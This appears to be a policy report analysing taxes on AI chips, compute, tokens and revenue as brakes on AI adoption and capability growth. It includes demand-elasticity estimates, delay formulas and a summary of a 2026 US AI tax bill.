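# Taxing AI revenue and computing power to slow AI deployment

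## What would be taxed, and why taxes are proposed as a brake on AI

An AI tax is a government charge on making or using artificial intelligence. It can apply to chips, computing power, the text a model produces or the money customers pay for AI. Most people who propose these taxes want the revenue, either for the general budget or for workers whose jobs disappear. Others mainly want to make AI more expensive, so that companies buy less of it and the technology spreads or advances more slowly.

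A tax could slow AI in two ways. It could slow the adoption of existing models, so that offices take them up over ten years instead of three, or it could delay the development of more powerful models. The two are connected because revenue from existing models helps fund new ones, but a tax can greatly slow one while barely affecting the other, depending largely on where in the production chain it is applied.

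### From the chip factory to the customer's bill

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the specialised chips at the start of the chain, and outside factories make them. A government could tax each chip when it is sold, require its owner to register it, or limit how many the factories make. Engineers measure a chip's work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, which other AI chips are often compared with, can perform roughly a million billion of them per second.

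The chips go into data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. A government could tax the electricity, the installed capacity or the rent that AI developers pay for machine time, or it could restrict construction instead. People in the industry call computing power, owned or rented, "compute".

AI developers use compute for research and for inference, which means running a finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. Research compute covers experiments, generating training data, and training itself, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. If a company tests an idea on fifty small models before training a large one, the compute for all fifty-one counts as research. A government could tax or cap research compute and leave inference alone, but telling the two apart may be hard.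 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Finally, a tax could apply to the customer's bill. Providers meter much of their service in tokens, which are small pieces of text, code or images, and a long word might count as two or three. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, many business customers pay by the token, while individuals can pay a flat monthly subscription. A token tax could therefore be a sum per token or a percentage of the metered bill, but a flat subscription has no obvious price per token to take a percentage of. A revenue tax avoids that problem because it takes a percentage of all the company's AI revenue, and the only remaining option is to tax profit.

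Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before a planned share sale, show how much the amount raised depends on what is taxed. In the first half of the year the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Of that spending, $2.38 billion went on serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If no one had changed their behaviour, a 10 per cent tax would have raised about $1.63 billion on revenue, about $0.9 billion on all compute and infrastructure spending, or about $0.59 billion on training, research and internal use alone. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing, because the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months.

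The smallest of those positive sums could still matter most for capability, because it makes every experiment more expensive, whereas the revenue tax is the same however much the company trains. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax in the form of a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. This would not apply to research compute or to Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, because those tokens aren't sold. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, Faivre and Cen (2026) make the general point that a token tax applies to downstream use, not to the upstream work that produces the models. It affects that work only if lower sales leave the developer with less to spend.

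### How a tax changes what people buy

An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price, and a specific tax is a fixed sum per unit. If a provider charges $10 for a million tokens, a 10 per cent ad valorem tax and a specific tax of $1 per million tokens both add $1. If the price falls to $5, the ad valorem tax falls to 50 cents, but the specific tax is still $1, or 20 per cent of the price.

A taxed company can pass some or all of the cost on to its customers. If a specific tax of $1 per unit raises the price from $10 to $10.80, the seller absorbs 20 cents and the pass-through is 80 per cent. How far customers then cut back depends on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, the 8 per cent price rise reduces use by 4 per cent. When pass-through is low, the price barely changes for customers, but the seller has less money to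 develop its next model.

AI prices are already falling. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. If a 10 per cent tax had taken effect on the day Opus 5.5 was released, and had been passed on to customers in full, they would still have paid about a third less than before.

Besides raising prices, a developer could respond to a tax by using less of what is taxed. Faivre and Cen give the example of a tax on AI's electricity consumption, which might lead a developer to design models that give shorter answers or to replace part of its system with more efficient algorithms. Both changes would fully achieve the goal of easing demand on the local power grid but at best partly achieve the goal of slowing AI, since the developer would get the same capability from less electricity.

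The textbook argument for taxing an activity to reduce it comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A Pigouvian tax equals that outside cost. If each megawatt-hour that a data centre draws adds $5 to its neighbours' electricity bills, the tax is $5 a megawatt-hour, and the operator uses only the power that is worth the full price. This approach sets no target for how much the activity should shrink. To use a tax as a brake, the government instead decides how fast it wants AI to spread or improve and looks for the rate that produces that pace. Supporters of a slowdown often borrow the Pigouvian argument, but nobody can calculate the Pigouvian rate for the harms they fear most.

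### Raising money, sharing gains, slowing down

The US tax code runs to about 5,000 pages. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, estimates that about 150 of them serve the two familiar functions of tax, which are to fund the government and to move resources from rich to poor. The rest exists to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) points out that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because the taxed behaviour has stopped.

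Proposals for AI taxes mix these functions. Some would replace the payroll tax revenue lost when software takes over a job. Others would share the gains, for instance by putting stock in AI companies into a public fund. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, object that a single tax cannot do everything. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI.

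A tax on AI can both raise revenue and reduce use, though at the extremes it does one at the expense of the other. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 10 per cent tax passed on in full to buyers collects nearly all the revenue its designers expected but reduces use by only about 5 per cent. Tobacco duties discourage smoking and also raise money, some of which California has spent on keeping schoolchildren from starting. A government still has to decide which goal matters more, because the answer affects what it should tax. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood prefer taxes on AI services sold to final users over taxes on hardware and compute, because the latter would discourage data-centre construction. For anyone who wants to slow the growth of AI capability, that is the reason to tax compute.

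### From robot tax to compute tax

The present debate draws on two older ideas, both of which Avi-Yonah dates back fifteen years or more. One was a tax on data, motivated mainly by privacy concerns and aimed at companies such as Google and Meta that earn advertising money from what they know about their users. The other was the robot tax, which Bill Gates made famous in February 2017. Gates argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and social security tax on it, so a robot that does the same work should be taxed similarly (Morris, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, 2017).

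Avi-Yonah classes the robot tax as a revenue measure. Gates wanted the revenue, but he also said governments should be willing to raise the tax level "and even slow down the speed" of automation, as quoted in Axios' *Bill Gates says robots should pay taxes* (2017). Slowing automation was therefore an early but secondary purpose of the tax. Governments' response was modest. South Korea's 2017 measure, often described as the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies investing in automation.

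The idea returned in the spring of 2026, this time with compute and tokens as the tax base. Both are already metered, whereas a robot is hard to define and an AI system has no body to count. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that economists and investors were taking a compute tax seriously. Korinek told the newspaper that half a year earlier one would have heard of it only in "very select circles", according to the summary in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Under one version data-centre operators would pay the tax, and under another customers would pay it by the token. Supporters disagreed on its purpose. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wanted the proceeds to go straight to ordinary people. Opponents objected to using the tax as a brake. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues for retraining workers instead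 of slowing AI's development. By then Virginia's legislators had approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, and a growing number of bills were appearing in Congress.

### Who wants a slowdown

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, told the *Journal* that a compute tax is "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". The Cato Institute (2026) quoted him in a critical article on the new interest in AI taxes.

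Johnson explains his reasons more clearly in an interview a month earlier, Curran (2026), *AI Threatens Jobs With Dignity, Says Nobel-Winning Economist*. He expects a net loss of good jobs in the United States, with many people pushed down from the middle, but not mass unemployment. Uber disrupted the taxi trade but created work for other drivers, whereas driverless taxis replace the driver and create only occasional small jobs, such as closing a stuck car door for $20. The speed of AI's spread makes the problem worse. Electricity took about 35 years to have its full effect on the economy because companies had to build new factories, but AI spreads over networks that already exist. He also thinks social media showed how hard it is to repair a technology's damage after habits have formed and the companies have money to spend on politics.

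This is a case for buying time, and a stronger one for slowing the use of AI than for slowing advances in its capability. In a paper for Brookings (2026), Johnson and his fellow economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor judge that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do everything people can do with their minds, is still distant. The automation that worries them doesn't depend on it. Their nine policies for steering AI towards tools that make workers' skills more valuable do not include a compute tax. The closest is to tax workers and machines more evenly. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax on labour at 25.5 per cent and on software and equipment at 5 per cent, and reports research finding that the gap leads firms to automate even where the machine has little or no advantage.

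If that is correct, a modest tax on automation might cost the economy little, because companies would first drop the projects that were barely profitable. But the argument supports a tax only up to the point where machines and workers are treated equally, and a tax meant to slow AI goes past that point. A compute tax also raises the cost of running the tools Johnson likes, such as an electrician's AI assistant, just as it does for systems that replace electricians.

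Slowing office adoption of present models does little to address the fear that a future model could help somebody build a biological weapon or escape human control altogether. Faivre and Cen treat this risk as an externality in Pigou's sense, because the developer keeps the gains from a more powerful model while everyone shares the risk. They concede that any estimate of the expected harm is speculative, so a Pigouvian tax rate can't be calculated.

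In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of existential risk and discloses that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does. That position doesn't call for a tax, but a tax would apply to every competitor within a country's jurisdiction at the same time, so no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by being careful.

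### Matching the tax to the harm

Faivre and Cen discuss which instrument might suit each harm. They do not rank the results or organise their discussion around slowing AI, so the last column below is an inference from where each tax would fall.

| Harm | Instrument | Weak point | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers, lost payroll tax | Tax on purchases of AI services, by token or by bill | Firms may build AI in-house | Use |
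| Strain on power and water | Tax on data-centre compute, or on electricity and water | Computing can move elsewhere | Use and capability |
| Unpaid use of creative work | Tax on training data or on generative-AI profits, with credits for paying creators | Hard to trace whose work a model uses | Little; it changes data practices |
| Market concentration | Tax on unusually high returns | Such returns are hard to identify | Little |
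| Catastrophic risk from large models | Tax on profits above a threshold | Same rate for good and bad uses | Little |
| Privacy loss, discrimination | Possibly none | A price could license the harm | Nothing |

The row on catastrophic risk pairs the harm that gives the strongest reason to hold back capability with a profits tax, which would hardly do so. Faivre and Cen admit that a profits tax does not tax any particular dangerous act. They choose it because it reaches the large developers, and because a tax that starts at a certain model size gives companies a reason to keep their models just below that size. Gordon and Patel add that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment that produced it. That may be less true of AI than of an oil company in a price spike, since AI investors are counting on enormous profits and would presumably invest less if they expected to lose a large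 share of them. Even so, the effect on capability would be indirect and hard to predict.

A rule elsewhere in the survey points to a different choice. Faivre and Cen argue that the tax should fall close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers have alternatives, and upstream when production causes harm that nobody can undo. By that rule, Johnson's worry about jobs supports taxing tokens and revenue, while the fear of catastrophe supports taxing chips, data centres and research compute.

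## How much delay a tax buys

On fairly ordinary assumptions, a 10 per cent tax on computing power delays AI by one to four weeks, and a 100 per cent tax delays it by a few months. The delay depends on the tax rate, how sensitive buyers and sellers are to price, and how fast the industry would grow without the tax. Fast growth shortens the delay because an industry that doubles every few months quickly makes up whatever the tax takes away.

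### From a tax rate to a date

Let d be the elasticity of demand without its minus sign, and let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers cut production when the price they keep falls by 1 per cent. Under a percentage tax t, sellers keep a price p and buyers pay (1 + t)p. The quantity supplied is then proportional to p^s and the quantity demanded to ((1 + t)p)^(−d). The market settles at the price where the two are equal, which gives

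quantity with the tax = quantity without it × (1 + t)^(−e), where e = sd/(s + d).

If s and d are both 2, e is 1, and a 100 per cent tax halves the quantity. If sellers can expand or shrink output at constant unit cost, s is effectively infinite, buyers pay the whole tax and e equals d. If sellers cannot change their output at all, as can happen for a while when chips are scarce, e is zero and they pay the tax out of their margins.

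The next step turns lost quantity into lost time. Effective compute is the physical amount of computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it doubles every D months, halving it sets the industry back D months. For any tax rate,

delay = D × e × log₂(1 + t).

The logarithm is the number of doublings the tax cancels. With e = 1 and D = 6, a 3 per cent tax cancels 0.043 of a doubling, which is a delay of about eight days. A 10 per cent tax causes a delay of 25 days, and a 100 per cent tax causes a delay of six months. A full year's delay requires a 300 per cent tax, because the taxed price must double again for each additional six months.

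A six-month doubling time means fourfold growth a year, and the real figure is probably higher. Developers buy more chips every year, and they also benefit from software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, places the results of many tests on one scale and estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Their earlier work, on models from 2012 to 2023, found about threefold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

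The table applies the formula to each of these estimates, assuming that e = 1 and that physical computing power triples every year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 3.8 months | 16 days | 3.8 months |
| 6× | 18× | 2.9 months | 12 days | 2.9 months |
| 16× | 48× | 2.1 months | 9 days | 2.1 months |
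| 60× | 180× | 1.6 months | 7 days | 1.6 months |

MIRI's figures describe catch-up, in which a developer uses less computation to reproduce what another developer's model could already do, so they fit a company that follows the leaders. The sixfold row is the better guide for new capabilities, though growth rates have been changing. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. A doubling time measured before then would overstate the delay a tax buys.

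### Shifting the curve and flattening it

A constant percentage tax lowers effective compute once but does not change its growth rate. If an industry's effective compute starts at 100 and doubles every six months, it grows to 200, 400 and 800. A 100 per cent tax with e = 1 cuts the starting level to 50, and compute then grows to 100, 200 and 400. The taxed industry is always six months behind where it would have been without the tax.

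Customers would see a similar effect in prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, which means it halved every ten or eleven weeks. At that pace, a customer who had to pay a 100 per cent tax would be back at the old price for the same quality in about eleven weeks.

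To keep computing power growing more slowly than it would untaxed, the government has to keep raising the tax rate. Suppose it wants physical computing power to grow twofold a year instead of threefold. Each year the quantity must fall by another third relative to the untaxed path, so with e = 1 the price multiplier must rise by half each year. The multiplier is 1.5 after one year, which means a tax of 50 per cent. The tax rises to 125 per cent in the second year, about 238 per cent in the third and about 660 per cent in the fifth. If e is 0.5, the multiplier must rise by a factor of 2.25 each year, and the first three rates are 125, 406 and 1,039 per cent.

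Even with tax rates this high, the price that buyers pay need not rise. If the pre-tax cost of a unit of computing falls by a third each year, a multiplier that rises by half each year cancels the fall, and buyers keep paying roughly what they pay today.

After three years on this schedule, the industry has grown eightfold. Without the tax it would have reached that size in 1.9 years, so the tax has delayed it by 13 months. The delay keeps growing under a rising tax but not under a constant one, which matters a good deal for the safety arguments later in this report.

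### How sensitive customers are

Estimates of the elasticity of demand for AI services range from about −0.06 to −1.1, though one pair of discounts suggests that demand is even more elastic. Almost all of these estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, because it publishes each model's prices and token counts.

At the low end, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) plotted each model's total use against its price and found a nearly flat line. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But these models differ enormously in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about 50 per cent more. Good models are both expensive and popular, so comparing models hides much of customers' reaction to price. The researchers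 did not try to establish cause and effect.

Anthropic compared tasks instead of models, using a million transcripts from August 2025 of businesses calling Claude from their own software. More expensive kinds of task were more common, mainly because programming is both expensive and a very common use of Claude. After adjusting for occupation and for how people worked with the model, Anthropic found that a 1 per cent higher cost was associated with 0.29 per cent less use. It calls the result preliminary, and cost explained only 2.5 per cent of the remaining variation in use. The result is also hard to apply to a tax, because it compares tasks with different costs and doesn't measure how businesses respond when the price of the same task rises.

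Demirer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of price. Hosting companies often sell the same open-source model at different prices, so model quality cannot explain why one host sells more than another. In 32,539 daily observations, a host with a 1 per cent higher price sold about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens. The estimate was 0.55 per cent before they adjusted for differences between models. OpenRouter's software caused part of the difference in sales, because it routes many requests by price.

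However, a customer who leaves an expensive host can buy the same model from another, and switching would not avoid a tax on all hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore say that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than the one they estimated.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis from New York University, gives a rough estimate of how much smaller. Lisk followed 53 models over 27 weeks. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so he grouped the models into 20 products by company and tier, such as one company's flagship models. To separate the effect of price from the effect of popularity, he used the number and quality of competing products to predict price. The average elasticity was −0.78, but this depends on a guess about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter. With a smaller assumed market, it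 is −1.10.

Most of that response comes from users switching between products. Lisk's price coefficient is −0.211, and he assumes that OpenRouter handles half the relevant market. Together these imply that if every price on OpenRouter rose by 1 per cent, total use there would fall by only about 0.1 per cent.

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the list price of two new models, Luna by 80 per cent and Terra by 20 per cent, as its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* confirms. OpenRouter was already selling both at half price, so the combined discounts were 90 and 60 per cent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times, while use of Sol, a sister model without a discount, rose to 1.1 times. Adjusted for Sol's growth, these increases imply price elasticities of about −1.1 for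 Luna and −1.8 for Terra.

According to OpenRouter, about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from rival laboratories. But most rivals' token counts kept rising, so some of the extra use was probably new. All three models had also been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, and a cheap new model attracts people who only want to try it.

The end of the sale may be more informative about a tax than its beginning, because the price of both models doubled when the half-price offer expired on 14 August, as it would under a 100 per cent tax. Over the next six days, customers used 38 per cent more tokens per day than the average during the offer. Six days is very short, and use had been growing throughout the offer, but there is no sign here that the doubled price drove customers away.

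The table converts the estimates into delays in the use of AI, not in its capabilities. The growth rate comes from the consultancy Bain, which found that companies' token use grew by 450 per cent in the year to December 2025, according to Fortune's *Why is AI spending increasing as tokens get cheaper* (2026). At that rate, token use doubles every 4.9 months. The table also assumes that customers pay the whole tax.

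| Source | What customers can switch to | Elasticity | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Models of different quality | −0.05 to −0.07 | 1 day | 7 to 10 days |
| Calculated from Lisk, all prices rising | Only AI outside OpenRouter, or no AI | −0.1 | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Other tasks | −0.29 | 6 days | 6 weeks |
| Lisk, one product | Another company or tier | −0.78 | 16 days | 3.8 months |
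| Demirer and colleagues | The same model from another host | −1.11 | 23 days | 5.4 months |
| OpenRouter, Terra | Nearly any other model | −1.8 | 37 days | 8.8 months |

The figures differ by a factor of about 30, but much of that difference comes from what customers could switch to. A tax on all AI services leaves them few alternatives, so the relevant short-run elasticity is probably well below 1.

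The long-run response could be quite different. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms need time to decide whether to use AI at all, so several years of low prices may increase use far more than a few weeks of them. In Bain's figures, the cost of tokens halved while use grew to 5.5 times its earlier level. That would imply an elasticity of about −2.5, but the models also improved greatly that year, and nobody knows how much of the growth would have happened at the old price. Fixed budgets counteract habit by making firms cut use when prices rise. Fortune mentions a company that has capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Where such a cap binds, the elasticity is −1, because spending stays fixed and token use falls in proportion to any price rise.

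None of these studies shows how an AI developer's chip purchases respond to price, so e = 1 is an assumption when applied to delays in capability.

### Algorithms improve without paying the tax

The rising tax caused a delay of 13 months because chips were the only source of growth in the example. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year and the tax doesn't affect them, the tax slows growth in effective compute from 18-fold a year to 12-fold. The same three years of rising rates, ending at 238 per cent, then cause a delay of about five months.

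Better algorithms seem to account for most AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. If algorithms improved independently of chips, a tax on chips would therefore not slow most of this progress.

Algorithmic progress depends at least partly on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, and note that both time horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. A tax that slows compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too, and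 the delay after three years would go back up to 13 months once the tax has had its full effect on research.

The model assumes there will be no runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware. If AI systems can do much of the research and get more out of each experiment, progress will depend less on compute. But the blogger felipecalerof observes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that some discoveries only work at scale. Training a model to reason would have achieved little with one the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however many experiments researchers had run. So the delay from this schedule is somewhere between five and 13 months, depending on how far clever ideas can replace big experiments.

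### Lost revenue means less research

A tax on customers also slows capability gains indirectly, by leaving developers less to spend on research. felipecalerof describes a loop in which revenue, investment and research reinforce one another, and says a tax on deployment only slows this loop somewhat and does not directly control capability.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a rough estimate of the effect. If customers had paid a 10 per cent tax in full and reacted with Lisk's elasticity of −0.78, they would have bought about 7 per cent less. Anthropic would have lost about $1.2 billion of its $16.29 billion revenue and saved perhaps $0.2 billion on serving customers. The net loss of $1 billion equals about a sixth of the $5.93 billion it spent on training, research and internal use.

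If every developer cut its research compute by a sixth and never made it up, the formula gives a delay of three weeks to two months, depending on how closely algorithms follow compute. That is longer than the direct effect of a 10 per cent tax in the first table. The estimate is probably too high, because −0.78 is an estimate for one product, and each seller would lose fewer customers if all sellers were taxed. A developer could also borrow, sell shares or cut other spending instead. Investors looking to profits ten years away may not care much about a 7 per cent fall in sales, unless they take the tax as a sign of worse to come.

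### What happens when the brake comes off

The formula gives every month of delay the same value. felipecalerof argues that most months are worth little, and that a slowdown at the wrong time can make things worse.

His argument starts from what he calls a critical window, the range of capabilities just short of a danger, where preparation is most useful. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI can learn most from systems that already show early forms of the problem. Governments are readiest to help displaced workers when displacement has visibly begun. In this view, the aim of a slowdown is to spend as much time as possible in such windows, provided that people use the time to prepare.

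If governments halt large training runs for six months, well before a window, then at best every later event happens six months later. The industry enters and leaves the window six months late, so it spends as long inside as it would have without the halt. A constant percentage tax has the same effect, because it also shifts the curve without changing its slope.

A halt also creates an overhang, because chips and algorithms keep improving while it lasts. When it ends, the same money buys a larger training run with better methods, and the prospect of a more powerful model attracts more money. Capability then rises faster than it would have without the halt, until it has made up part of the delay. If the industry reaches the window during this catch-up period, it passes through more quickly than if nobody had intervened. The risk is greatest after a long or severe halt that ends shortly before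 the window.

felipecalerof concludes that a slowdown should begin before the window and last until preparation has stopped paying off. That needs growth to be slower for years, which under a tax means the rising schedule. It doesn't remove the overhang, though. As chips and algorithms improve, it becomes cheaper to reach the forbidden level, so more companies and countries can do it, and the jump that awaits anyone who cheats becomes larger. Governments then have to loosen the brake or start restricting chip factories and research themselves, which would be far more costly.

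He also gives reasons to expect a smaller overhang in a long slowdown:

- Chip makers improve by producing in volume. Five years of weaker demand would leave them with less experience and smaller economies of scale, so hardware itself would improve more slowly. Six months would hardly affect them.
- Developers already want more compute than they can get. Even with weaker demand they might use everything the factories produce, and no idle stock would build up.
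- A slowdown that still permits some progress uses up part of the overhang along the way, which a complete halt does not.
- Progress may run into physical limits or a shortage of new ideas. If the slowdown lasts until then, there is nothing left to catch up on.

He isn't confident about how these forces balance, and nobody has measured them. The kind of tax probably matters. A tax on chips reduces how many chips factories make, so after repeal a company would have to wait for new ones. Better algorithms would be available immediately, so they would make up most of the sprint. A ban on large training runs, by contrast, could leave whole data centres free for use on the day it expires.

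As AI becomes more useful, companies are willing to pay more for it, so they use more of it if the tax rate stays constant. Less unmet demand builds up as a result, but felipecalerof notes that the tax also slows deployment less over time.

### Slowing AI or collecting money

Gordon and Patel object that one tax cannot do both jobs well, and the same formula can make their objection exact. If buyers spend 100 before the tax and sellers can supply any amount at the same cost per unit, the government collects 100 × t × (1 + t)^(−d), where t is the tax rate written as a fraction.

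With d = 1, a 10 per cent tax raises 9.1 and reduces use by 9 per cent. A 100 per cent tax halves use and raises 50, half of what it would raise if customers did not react. Tripling the rate to 300 per cent raises only 75. With d = 2, revenue peaks at 25, at a rate of 100 per cent, because above that rate the fall in use outweighs the higher tax. At 300 per cent, revenue is about 19 and use is 94 per cent lower than with no tax. A treasury that depended on the money would want to stop at 100 per cent, even if there were a strong case for a higher rate.

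If d is below 1, a higher rate always brings in more revenue. Short-run evidence suggests that this is the case for a tax on all AI services. With d = 0.29, Anthropic's figure, a 100 per cent tax would raise about 82 and reduce use by 18 per cent. The tax would therefore raise plenty of money but disappoint people who wanted it to slow deployment. If customers find substitutes over time, the tax will reduce use more and raise less revenue than forecast.

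Gordon and Patel add that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This is certainly true for any given model. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes $60 million of compute now will take $10 million next year, and a 10 per cent tax on it will drop from $6 million to $1 million. Developers have so far spent the savings on larger models, so total compute has grown. As long as they continue to do so, the overall tax base will not shrink, but the tax on reaching a given level of capability will still fall by five sixths a year.

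## Taxes on AI revenue and on tokens

A revenue tax takes a share of what customers pay for AI, so its base does not shrink when models become cheaper to train. The rates now before Congress start at 2 or 3 per cent. If customers paid all of such a tax, it would delay the use of AI by about two weeks at most and barely affect research. A government that wanted to slow AI more could raise the rate, but measurement problems would then matter much more.

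### How a tax on turnover works

A turnover tax applies to all the money a company takes in from sales, while corporate income tax applies only to what is left after costs. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. They would owe a turnover tax immediately. At 3 per cent, Anthropic would have owed $489 million on its sales in the first half of 2026. If it had absorbed all of this, its operating loss would have grown from $693 million to about $1.18 billion.

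A turnover tax falls more heavily on companies with lower profit margins. A 3 per cent tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, and half the profit of one that keeps 6 cents.

In the delay formula, the tax is a mark-up on the price the seller keeps, but a revenue tax is a share of the full price the buyer pays. A revenue tax at rate r is equivalent to a mark-up of r/(1 − r). The difference is trivial for a 3 per cent revenue tax, which is equivalent to a 3.1 per cent mark-up, but it is large at high rates. The government would have to take 75 per cent of revenue to match a 300 per cent mark-up.

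Somebody also has to decide which revenue comes from AI. Revenue from tokens and chatbot subscriptions plainly does, but many companies include an AI assistant in a larger product. Suppose an office-software package costs $30 a month, and the software and the assistant cost $20 each when sold separately. Accountants usually divide the price of a bundle in proportion to the separate prices, so $15 would count as AI revenue and a 3 per cent tax would be 45 cents. If the seller raises the separate price of the software to $40, the assistant's share drops to $10 and the tax to 30 cents, even though customers still pay $30 for the same bundle. If the seller stops offering the assistant separately, the tax office has no price for it to use in the calculation.

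Sales between affiliated companies cause a similar problem. A group that owns both an AI developer and an advertising business can have the developer supply its model to the advertising business for almost nothing, so that the value appears as advertising revenue. Tax authorities usually respond by basing the tax on the price an unrelated buyer would have paid. This works well if outsiders buy the same model, but otherwise that price is hard to estimate.

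A tax on every sale also builds up along the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells $40 of tokens to a software firm, which uses them in a product that it sells to a law firm for $100. At a tax rate of 3 per cent, the developer and the software firm together pay $4.20. If the software firm had built its own model, the total would have been $3. Companies can therefore save tax by doing everything in-house, which is easier for large ones.

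### The Casar, Jacobs and Foushee bill

On 6 August 2026, Democratic Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs through a new agency modelled on the public-works programmes of the 1930s.

The tax applies to companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, each company would pay whichever of these two amounts is higher every year:

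- 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 per cent of what it receives for AI services, plus the value of certain transactions with related companies

Some research and non-profit uses are exempt. The two rates stay the same while unemployment is 5 per cent or lower, and a formula raises both if it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them, so it is slightly higher than the headline rate.

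The token levy exceeds the revenue levy only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company that sells tokens at list price therefore pays 3 per cent of revenue. The token levy matters for companies that give AI away, sell it at a discount or bundle it with other products, as these invented examples show.

| Company | AI revenue | Market value of tokens | 3% of revenue | 2% of token value | Tax due |
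|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells tokens at list price | $100m | $100m | $3m | $2m | $3m |
| Sells flat subscriptions to heavy users | $100m | $200m | $3m | $4m | $4m |
| Sells a software bundle and attributes little of the price to AI | $20m | $100m | $0.6m | $2m | $2m |
| Offers free AI answers in a search engine | $0 | $100m | $0 | $2m | $2m |

A company whose tokens are worth as much as its real AI revenue can therefore avoid at most a third of the tax by relabelling that revenue. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar gave a different reason for the double test, saying that it stops companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. The last row of the table is uncertain because *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the base as tokens that companies sell, which would leave out free services.

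For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This may be hard to establish. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) gives the example of a law firm that adopts AI and then hires fewer associates and paralegals without dismissing anyone.

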